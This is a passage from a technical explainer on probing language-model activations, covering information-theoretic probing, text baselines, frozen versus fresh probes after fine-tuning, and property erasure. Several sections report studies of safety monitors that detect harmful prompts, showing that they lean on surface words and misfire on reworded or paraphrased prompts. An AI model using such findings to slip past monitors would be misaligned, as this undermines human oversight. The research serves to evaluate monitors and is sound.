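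The codelength still depends on the kind of probe, and two models are comparable only if the analyst uses the same examples and the same blocks for both. Overconfident errors also add many bits. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits for that label. A more serious problem is that a surface cue produces a misleadingly short codelength. If every harmful prompt in a data set contains the word "bomb", a probe will learn the labels quickly from any activations that reveal the word.

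### If the text already contains the answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be a sentence, R the model's activations for it, and T the property of interest.

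1. The activations are a fixed function of the sentence.
2. Applying a function to data cannot increase the information the data carry about anything else. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. So I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. No two sentences produce the same activations, so some function, however complicated, recovers the sentence from them.
4. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

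Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S). The activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

The first two premises imply that activations can't contain more information than the text, and the third rules out their containing less. Pimentel and colleagues call the third premise mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. They set aside the limited precision of numbers in a computer. For a decoder, R has to include the activation at the last token.

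If the argument is right, we know whether a representation contains a property before training any probe. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model on this question would also be pointless, because both preserve whatever information the sentence contains. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that larger probes are better, because any probe's average loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. They object to control tasks because selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and because the ideal solution to a control task is a simple lookup table.

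Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why their argument is of limited use in practice. They probed a multilingual version of BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, because its activations identify the word. Yet the estimates of information about parts of speech were lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages, including Turkish, where the shortfall was 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tags. In these languages, even the best of the 50 probes trained for each estimate failed to extract information that must have been there. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data, and they recommend that future work focus on how easily information can be extracted.

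Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits. Ordinary information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, an encrypted message is as informative as the original, though for anyone else it is close to useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

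I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without R as input, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss with R as input. Their difference is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it measures the information about T that a linear probe can use if V contains only linear classifiers.

Suppose an input consists of two random bits, and the property is whether they differ. The input determines the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a logistic-regression probe on the two bits can do no better than assign a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. If a layer then computes a new coordinate that is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise, the same kind of probe can predict the property perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. This doesn't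 violate the data-processing inequality, because the mutual information is still 1 bit. The new coordinate only makes existing information easier to use, as *Data Checklist* (2024) says of learned features in general.

The point about presence still holds under this reply, but comparing models is useful again. Fine-tuning cannot add information that the sentence lacks, but it can make a property much easier to extract. Every result is relative to a family of probes, so a claim about extractability must specify that family. Testing whether the model uses the property still requires an intervention.

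### What a classifier can do with the text alone

The controls so far do not detect surface cues. To check for these, the analyst trains a simple classifier on the text itself, often using counts of words and short word sequences, with the same labels and split but no language model. If this classifier matches the probe, the analyst cannot use this data set to show that the activations offer anything beyond the vocabulary. The classifier has to be simple because Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. A study of transferring probes between models, described in the next section, included a baseline of this kind.

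A probe can even score lower than a baseline. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model encodes the path it is about to reject. It scored a probe on matched pairs of cases and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right, while a baseline given the text and the model's eventual choice got 19.5%. Including the choice was important because, with few options, knowing which one the model took can reveal the rejected one by elimination. The probe gave no evidence that the model encodes the rejected path, though the result does not prove that the encoding is absent.

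When a probe outperforms a strong baseline, the useful quantity is how much the activations add to that baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this as usable information beyond the baseline. For example, an analyst can train one classifier on word counts and another on word counts plus activations, then compare their losses.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes that detect malicious prompts with a text-only baseline. They used instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each dataset combined one public collection of malicious prompts with one of harmless prompts, and they held out 20% for testing. The probe received the last token's activation from the last layer. Its accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and dataset.

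They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word or phrase as if the words were independent. Using counts of single words and word pairs, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, with most combinations above 95%. Saying that they "matched" the probes is slightly generous for the weakest cases, but word counts were enough to achieve most of the probes' apparent success. The probes may not have relied on the same words, but this test cannot show whether they did.

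Three further experiments give more direct evidence. In the first, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. In the second, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewrites, and the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. In the third, they tested harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes labelled 40% to 80% of them as malicious.

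The probes also missed most malicious prompts in new data. After training on one malicious collection and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, they detected between 0% and 31% of the malicious prompts in another collection, HarmBench. They were right on 79% to 95% of new harmless prompts, so they labelled most unfamiliar text as harmless. Phrasing may be part of the reason, since one of the malicious training sets consisted of questions, while HarmBench, like Alpaca, mostly gives instructions. The probes might also have labelled the paraphrases as harmless because they were unfamiliar. A test on paraphrased prompts that were still harmful would have helped to check this.

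Wang and colleagues show that their probes relied on surface patterns, but their evidence doesn't establish that this reliance is inherent to probing, as they describe it. When they directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on both malicious and harmless collections. The models could evidently distinguish the two, but the probes could separate the training classes without using this distinction, because the classes came from different sources with different styles. Adding the harmless rewrites to the training set as negative examples would have removed that cue, just as negated statements do for probes of truth.

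They also compared three instruction-tuned models with the pre-trained versions. Every probe was at least 99% accurate on familiar data, and detection of malicious prompts from a new collection was poor throughout:

| Model | Pre-trained version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

The paper reports that instruction tuning marginally improved detection on new data, but in these figures detection was lower after tuning for two of the three models. Probes on the pre-trained models reached the same near-perfect scores, and word counts were enough to reach most of them. An analyst who had probed only the tuned models would have missed this, and might have credited safety training with a clear internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

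## Comparing probes before and after fine-tuning

To see what fine-tuning changed, the analyst has to probe the base model as well. The analyst can either train a separate probe on each model (the one trained on the fine-tuned model is called a fresh probe) and compare the scores, or train a single probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model (a frozen probe).

### Two designs and their outcomes

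A fresh probe can use any direction in activation space, so its score measures how extractable the property is after fine-tuning, wherever the model encodes it. The score of a frozen probe also depends on whether the encoding has moved, because the probe can use only the direction that worked in the base model.

Suppose a probe for past tense is 95% accurate on a base model. After fine-tuning, the same probe, kept frozen, is only 60% accurate, but a fresh probe trained on the fine-tuned model is 95% accurate. Together, these results suggest that the model encodes tense as clearly as before, but differently. An analyst who used only the frozen probe might conclude that the model no longer encoded tense, and one who used only the fresh probe would see no change.

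| Fresh probe against the base score | Frozen probe against the base score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Unchanged, as far as this probe can detect |
| Same | Lower | Moved: equally extractable, but along a different direction |
| Lower | Lower | Less extractable: the information is gone, or this kind of probe finds it harder to read |
| Higher | Same or higher | More extractable, and the old direction still works |
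| Higher | Lower | More extractable, but along a different direction |

A frozen probe should not beat a fresh one by much, because the frozen probe is one of the classifiers that training the fresh probe could have produced. If it does, the fresh probe probably had too few training examples, or the test data differ systematically from the training data.

A frozen probe, trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one, works only because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each coordinate of an activation keeps roughly its old meaning. The coordinates of two models trained separately from scratch don't correspond in this way, so an analyst would learn nothing if a probe trained on one failed on the other. The analyst also has to keep the layer, tokens and pooling the same, and standardise the new activations with the base model's means and standard deviations.

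A frozen probe can also fail simply because its threshold no longer fits. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, all the probe's scores shift by the same amount. The ranking of the examples stays the same, and so does the AUC, but accuracy at the old threshold may fall to chance. A new threshold would repair the probe, because the encoding has not rotated. Analysts should therefore report both AUC and accuracy.

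### What the encoder studies found

Early studies used fresh probes on encoders. Mosbach and colleagues trained 390 linear probes for their study of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The rise in word-order scores after fine-tuning on grammar depended on how they pooled the activations, as these averages for layers 7 to 12 show:

| Model | Gain when reading the first token | Gain when averaging all tokens |
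|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.73 points | 1.45 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.35 points | 1.74 points |
| ALBERT | 3.39 points | 0.66 points |

Judging grammar requires attention to word order, but most of the information about word order was already in the models before fine-tuning, spread over positions other than the first token. Fine-tuning raised the first-token scores in the first column far more than the scores for the average over all tokens. If the models had learned much that was new, the two should have risen by a similar amount. In only very few cases did fine-tuning lift the first-token score above what a probe could already achieve by averaging the base model's activations.

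The way the models were fine-tuned suggests why information about word order moved to the first token. The classification layer read only that token's activation, so training favoured any change that gathered useful information there. To check this, Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa once with a classifier that read the first token and once with one that read the average of all tokens. The first token's attention spread over many more words in the last three layers with the first classifier, but changed little with the second. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not intervene on the attention. The 1.74 points that remain after averaging could also be a small real gain. Still, the data fit better with word order becoming easier to extract at the first token than with fine-tuning adding knowledge of word order.

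Pooling explains less of the losses after fine-tuning on film reviews. RoBERTa's score still fell by 4.9 points with averaged activations, compared with 7.2 points at the first token. To find the source of such changes, Mosbach and colleagues attached the base model's word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned encoders. This layer acted much like a frozen probe, since it worked only on activations that still resembled the base model's. Its predictions got worse with fine-tuning, more so after film reviews than after the grammar task. When the team replaced the top fine-tuned layers with the base model's, they found that most of the damage came from the last layers.

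Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, credit Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) with the same finding, that fine-tuning changes upper layers more than lower ones. Merchant's team studied only BERT, using edge probes and structural probes. According to Mosbach and colleagues, Merchant's team also found that fine-tuning BERT to parse sentences raised the score of a probe for phrases, and took this as a sign of better linguistic knowledge. The pooling results are a reason to be careful with that inference, because a higher score may mean only that information the model already had became easier to read at the positions tested.

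Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on five tasks and studied how the activations moved, using an algorithm that groups them into clusters. Each cluster contains examples with only one label, and no two clusters overlap. In the smallest model, the algorithm needed 3,936 clusters to cover the part-of-speech labels before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. In a larger model with 12 layers, most of the tasks had one cluster per label before fine-tuning, so a linear classifier could already separate the labels. Fine-tuning still pushed these clusters further apart. They moved in different directions, which rules out a rescaling of the whole space.

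Whether the clusters for one task move apart depends on the task used for fine-tuning. Zhou and Srikumar measured this for preposition function, a task in which the label gives the meaning that a preposition expresses. They fine-tuned the 12-layer model on various tasks and then trained fresh neural-network probes for preposition function:

| Fine-tuned on | Average change in a label's distance to its nearest neighbour | Probe accuracy |
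|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role, a similar task | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions under one label, so it makes sense that training on it drew them together. But flat boundaries could still separate the preposition labels in the data after this training. The 4.5-point fall therefore means that the distinctions became "less extractable" but did not disappear.

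Fine-tuning preserved the overall layout of the clusters. Even in the upper layers, the distances between clusters before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5. Zhou and Srikumar informally describe the change in the upper layers as "slight", but that is too weak a word for a correlation that may be only a little above 0.5. They also cite Mosbach and colleagues among those who found that fine-tuning does not lose linguistic information, although that study left the question open.

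### Whether the fine-tuning data caused the change

A fresh probe may score higher after fine-tuning just because the model was trained further, whatever the data. Testing this requires a control model trained for the same amount without the ingredient of interest.

Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, used controls of this kind. They trained Llama-3-8B further on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments, and added copies of sentences with words replaced by related ones. "The tired coach ran home" might become "The tired trainer ran home". They trained each control model on repeats of the original sentences instead, so that the total amount of training matched. Probes for parts of speech improved after the training with substitutions, but much of the improvement also appeared in the controls, so it can't be attributed to the substitutions. The clearest effect came from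 using a dictionary to replace nouns, verbs and adjectives together. Those models scored about 0.17 percentage points higher than their controls on average across layers, and about 0.45 points higher at the last layer probed.

Their study also gives a reason not to treat the size of an internal change as a measure of its importance. Iyer and Shani compared each model's activations with the base model's using centred kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. The models with all three kinds of substitution had changed most, with an average of 0.743, and those with only verb substitutions had changed least, with an average of 0.810. But verb substitutions gave the best average results on later classification tasks in six of eight settings. (The alignment averages include the control models, so they do not isolate the effect of the substitutions.)

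### Frozen probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

A company with a working monitor would like to keep using it when releasing a new version of a model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether this is possible for probes that detect harmful requests. The paper cites earlier evidence that probes often transfer from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, as dictionaries of features usually do. Distillation could be a harder test, because it can involve training on hundreds of thousands of long answers.

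The study used four base models and two fine-tuned versions of each. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. The other was an instruction-tuned version from the base model's developer. The probe was a logistic regression on the average activation of a prompt's last eight tokens.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words such as "kill". The prompts fall into eight groups, each with safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups, chose its layer using only those groups, and tested it on the eighth. The table gives the average AUC over the eight tests. The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and "rotation" is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

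| Base model | Successor | Base probe on base model | Frozen probe | Fresh probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
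| | Instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The frozen probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, with changes in AUC between −0.011 and +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The four distilled models had rotations of 30° or more and changes between −0.011 and +0.010. Qwen2.5-14B gained the most, with a rotation of 17°.

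The fresh probes still scored higher than the frozen ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so keeping an old probe does lose something. The successors were slightly easier to probe than their base models, and the frozen probes captured only part of that improvement. In terms of the table of outcomes, the property became somewhat more extractable and the old direction still worked.

The estimates are also uncertain. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval around the change of −0.003 extends down to −0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because any two of the eight tests share most of their training data. Tsatsos claims only that the observed accuracy is similar and relies on the agreement among the four families.

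Distillation rotated the safety direction and directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these unrelated directions in the same way as the safety direction, using labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family. An analyst who measured only the safety direction might have wrongly concluded that distillation specifically changed how the model handles harm.

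Comparing the weights of two logistic-regression probes is a poor substitute for measuring this angle, because the weights can differ even when the underlying encodings agree. For the distilled models, the weights of the frozen and fresh probes had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77, but Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ. A few coordinates also have very large values and can dominate the angle, so Tsatsos first divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Without this step, the cosine for one family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were held out.

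A frozen probe can also keep working after fine-tuning because the model hardly changed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had cosines of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos excluded these models because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works on a changed model. The distilled models had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96, so they had changed enough for this test.

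### Why a rotated direction still separates the classes

The effect of a rotation on a linear probe depends on the cosine of the angle, which is 0.82 for 35°. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so directions 35° apart are very closely aligned by comparison.

Suppose the fine-tuned model's safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread σ, with their centres a distance D apart. A probe that reads along the line between the centres measures the full gap, so the separation in units of spread is D/σ. A frozen probe reads along a line at an angle θ to this one. Along that line the centres are only D cos θ apart, but the spread is still σ because the clouds are round. The separation is therefore

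d = (D/σ) cos θ

If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a fresh probe has an AUC of 0.93, a frozen probe would have an AUC of about 0.92 at 17°, 0.89 at 35°, 0.77 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°. Moderate rotations lower the AUC only slightly because the cosine of the angle falls slowly at first.

This loss is relative to a fresh probe, so a frozen probe can keep its original AUC despite a rotation. Suppose the spread is 1 in every direction, and the gap between the classes in the base model is (2, 0). The base probe reads only the first coordinate and has an AUC of 0.92. If fine-tuning rotated the gap by 35° without lengthening it, to about (1.64, 1.15), the frozen probe would measure a gap of 1.64 and its AUC would fall to 0.88. If fine-tuning instead added a difference in the second coordinate,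 giving (2, 1.4), the gap would also rotate by 35°, but the frozen probe would still measure 2 and keep its AUC of 0.92. A fresh probe would use both coordinates and reach 0.96.

Tsatsos's results look more like the second case, with frozen scores close to the old ones and fresh scores a little higher. The cosine rule predicts that frozen probes on the distilled models will keep 82% to 86% of the separation that fresh probes find. They kept 88% to 98%, possibly because real clouds are not round and part of the rotation went into directions that a probe ignores. But the intervals for individual families are wide, and the instruction-tuned models did not consistently exceed the prediction. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory and uses the cosine rule as a reference point, not as a model of the data.

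### What the frozen probes were detecting

If a frozen probe still works after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning preserved whatever the probe detects. The harm probes may have detected something other than harm. A probe that relies partly on vocabulary should transfer well, because both models still have to process the same words.

On XSTest, vocabulary was not enough. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728. The probes on the base models beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. Tsatsos then tested the same classifiers on OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The text-only classifier scored 0.640, and the margin shrank in three of the four families:

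| Base model | Margin over text on XSTest | Margin over text on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they evidently respond partly to the appearance of harm. These figures depend on OR-Bench's labels, which come from its moderation process and may contain errors.

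The frozen probes also transferred from the base models to their successors on the second test set, with AUC changes of −0.015 to +0.053. The gap between fresh and frozen probes was less consistent here than on XSTest. Fresh probes scored about 0.06 higher on two of the instruction-tuned models, but on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B the frozen probe scored about 0.76 and the fresh one 0.735. Both probes were trained on XSTest, and the direction that best fits one data set may not be the best on another.

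The thresholds transferred less well than the rankings. On the distilled models, the frozen probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. AUC does not capture this increase, which would matter a great deal to users whose requests the monitor blocked. The threshold also transferred poorly between datasets. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

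The study covers only one distillation recipe and base models from two developers. Tsatsos gave every model the raw prompts so that all would process identical tokens, but users normally reach an instruction-tuned model through a chat format, where a frozen probe might behave differently. The study also did not measure how the models respond to harmful requests, so the probes could have transferred perfectly to a model that had started to refuse every such request.

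### Behaviour can change long before the encoding

The studies above mostly compare a model before fine-tuning with the same model at the end. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed small models throughout fine-tuning. Their main experiments used an artificial language with exactly known rules. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into two symbols. Each of these expands into two more, and after four levels of expansion there are 16 visible tokens. In the main case there were 24 possible symbols, each with six alternative expansions at every level. The alternatives work like synonyms, because they are different ways of expressing the same symbol.

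The team pre-trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full language. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. Nothing in this data directly penalised the deleted expansions.

At first, about half of the expansions in the model's output were ones that Luo and colleagues had deleted, but this share quickly fell to nearly zero. To find out whether the model still encoded the deleted expansions, they trained a new linear probe at each checkpoint to identify a hidden symbol. They trained the probe on sequences with only the surviving expansions and tested it on sequences that expressed the symbol with a deleted one. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented the two as the same symbol. Its accuracy stayed near 100% after the model had stopped producing the deleted expansions,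 and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

The model could also still interpret these expansions. When they appeared earlier in a sequence, the model predicted the final token almost as well as possible until around the time its internal representations changed. So the model was still using the encoding, although the team inferred this from its predictions without altering its activations.

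Luo and colleagues explain the two timescales by the way weights move during training. If every update pushes a weight the same way, then after t updates at learning rate η it has moved a distance of about ηt. If the pushes are random they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. Moving a fixed distance c therefore takes

t = c/η with consistent pushes, and t = (c/η)² with random ones.

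Tripling the learning rate should make a change that training drives directly happen three times as fast, and a change caused by accumulated noise nine times as fast. Across three learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.0003, the output changed at a rate proportional to the learning rate, while the encoding was lost at a rate proportional to its square. This suggests that training drove the change in behaviour directly, while the encoding was lost through accumulated noise.

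Two further experiments support this account. The first changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The suppression levelled off, but the encoding decayed on the same schedule as before. The second added a pull towards the pre-trained weights. A strong enough pull preserved the encoding for the whole run and left the initial suppression unchanged.

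They also retrained the model on the full language, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. After the suppression but before the loss of the encoding, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. Once the encoding was lost, this advantage remained only at the top level. This test used a single run. Relearning started to slow before the probe's accuracy fell, so slow relearning alone does not show that the encoding is gone.

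The artificial-language experiment shows that a model can stop a behaviour almost completely while a newly trained probe finds no change in the encoding behind it. The language's rules are known, so the probe's labels are exact, which is rarely possible with natural language. The experiment does not show how long an encoding lasts in a real model. Its fine-tuning only removed options, whereas real fine-tuning usually also teaches something new. The fine-tuning also ran for up to ten million updates, ten times as long as pre-training, while developers normally fine-tune for far less time than they pre-train.

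Encodings can change much sooner than this. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews for a single pass, or roughly 2,100 updates, which made word order harder to extract. Their model was learning a new task, and a classification layer had replaced the word-prediction layer, so nothing in the training required the model to keep the information it had used to predict words.

Luo and colleagues also tried natural language. They pre-trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Within the first 100 updates, it stopped writing French well. After about 100 updates, its activations for coherent French sentences began to look more like those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. Before that point, the model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained on both languages, but afterwards it needed much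 more training. English and Turkish gave a similar result. The stages came in the same order as with the artificial language, but the slow stage began after a thousandth as many updates as pre-training had taken.

In the test closest to ordinary practice, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python files rewritten in a single formatting style. They found the same separation between the models' output and their internal representations only "in limited cases", so their conclusion that it is a general phenomenon of fine-tuning is too strong. The bilingual models are better evidence that it can happen outside an artificial language, but to tell whether it happens in a model of practical size, an analyst would have to measure both the model's output and what it encodes internally at several points during fine-tuning.

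## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A high probe score shows that a property is readable from a model's activations, but the model's output may not depend on it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers x, y and z, computes three hidden values, and outputs the sum of the inputs:

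h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x + y + z, h₃ = z

output = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃

For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y for every input. But setting that unit to zero leaves the output at 9, because the unit's outgoing weight is zero. Setting the second unit to zero changes the output to 0.

The output does depend on x + y, but only through the second unit, where the sum is mixed with z. A claim that the model uses x + y therefore has to specify which encoding it uses. Deleting the first unit doesn't remove x + y from the hidden layer, since a linear probe can still compute it as h₂ − h₃. Both complications also arise in language models, where they are much harder to detect.

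### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models trained on real text encode information they don't need for their task. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar data sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

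Probes then tried to predict each property. These are the results for one model, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence:

| Property | Trained on ordinary data | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across four kinds of model and all three properties, holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probe could not have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the test set did not appear in its training set. The control data for tense probably still contained some other tenses, because the automatic labels agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time.

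Much of the information the probe found came from the pre-trained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the averaging model from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell by 8 to 9 points for subject number and object number, and from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense. The probe still scored 11 points above guessing on tense, but this did not depend on the task requiring tense, since models with random starting vectors scored about the same whether or not tense varied in their training data.

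In an artificial version of the task, the model had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Half the strings, chosen at random, had the letter "c" inserted, so it carried no information about the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Models with smaller activations encoded it less, which suggests that spare capacity lets models retain irrelevant information.

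None of these models was a transformer, so the figures don't show how often current language models encode properties that their training task doesn't require. The experiments also show only that the training task didn't require the property. A model trained entirely on past-tense sentences might still respond to tense, and testing this requires changing its activations.

### Removing a property by repeated projection

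Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Call its weight vector w.
2. Remove the part of each activation h that lies along w:

   h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until the latest classifier is at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.
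4. Feed the edited activations through the rest of the model and measure how the output changes.

Suppose h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1). Then h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so we subtract 2 × (1, 1) and get (1, −1), whose dot product with w is zero. The classifier can therefore no longer distinguish this vector from any other edited activation. Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. If a property has many labels, each round removes many directions.

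Any large edit may harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the model the correct label as an extra input and retrained only the part after the edit. If performance then recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

They applied the test to the last layer of BERT, which the model uses to predict words. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it was predicting, and it predicted 94% of words correctly before any edit. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object.

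| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
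| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results are strong evidence that the model uses parts of speech at this layer. Removing the fine-grained tags lowered accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions did, and giving the tags back restored it to 92.7%. A probe easily found phrase boundaries, but removing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used them.

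They also conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, but the evidence is much weaker. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and the random control did nearly as much damage. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%. When the team hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's pre-training, accuracy fell to 4.7% whether they removed dependency directions or random ones, which by their own criterion is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

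Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. With the word hidden, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it shows that a conclusion about what the model uses can depend on the kind of input.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.09 in absolute value, but six properties are too few to rule out a substantial positive or negative correlation. The contrast between fine-grained parts of speech and phrase boundaries is more convincing, because the probe scored above 80% on both but only one mattered to the output.

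### Erasing a property in one step

INLP removes so many directions partly because it takes each one from a classifier's weights instead of from the difference between the classes' average activations. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 1) and the classifier's direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0, 1), which the next classifier can use.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that needs to be applied only once. It rests on a theorem that every linear classifier does no better than a constant guess, measured by average loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The theorem covers the usual convex losses, including the one used in logistic regression. With these losses, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if each example were replaced by the mean of its class. If those means are identical, the classifier gives the same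 output for all of them, which is equivalent to a constant guess.

Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

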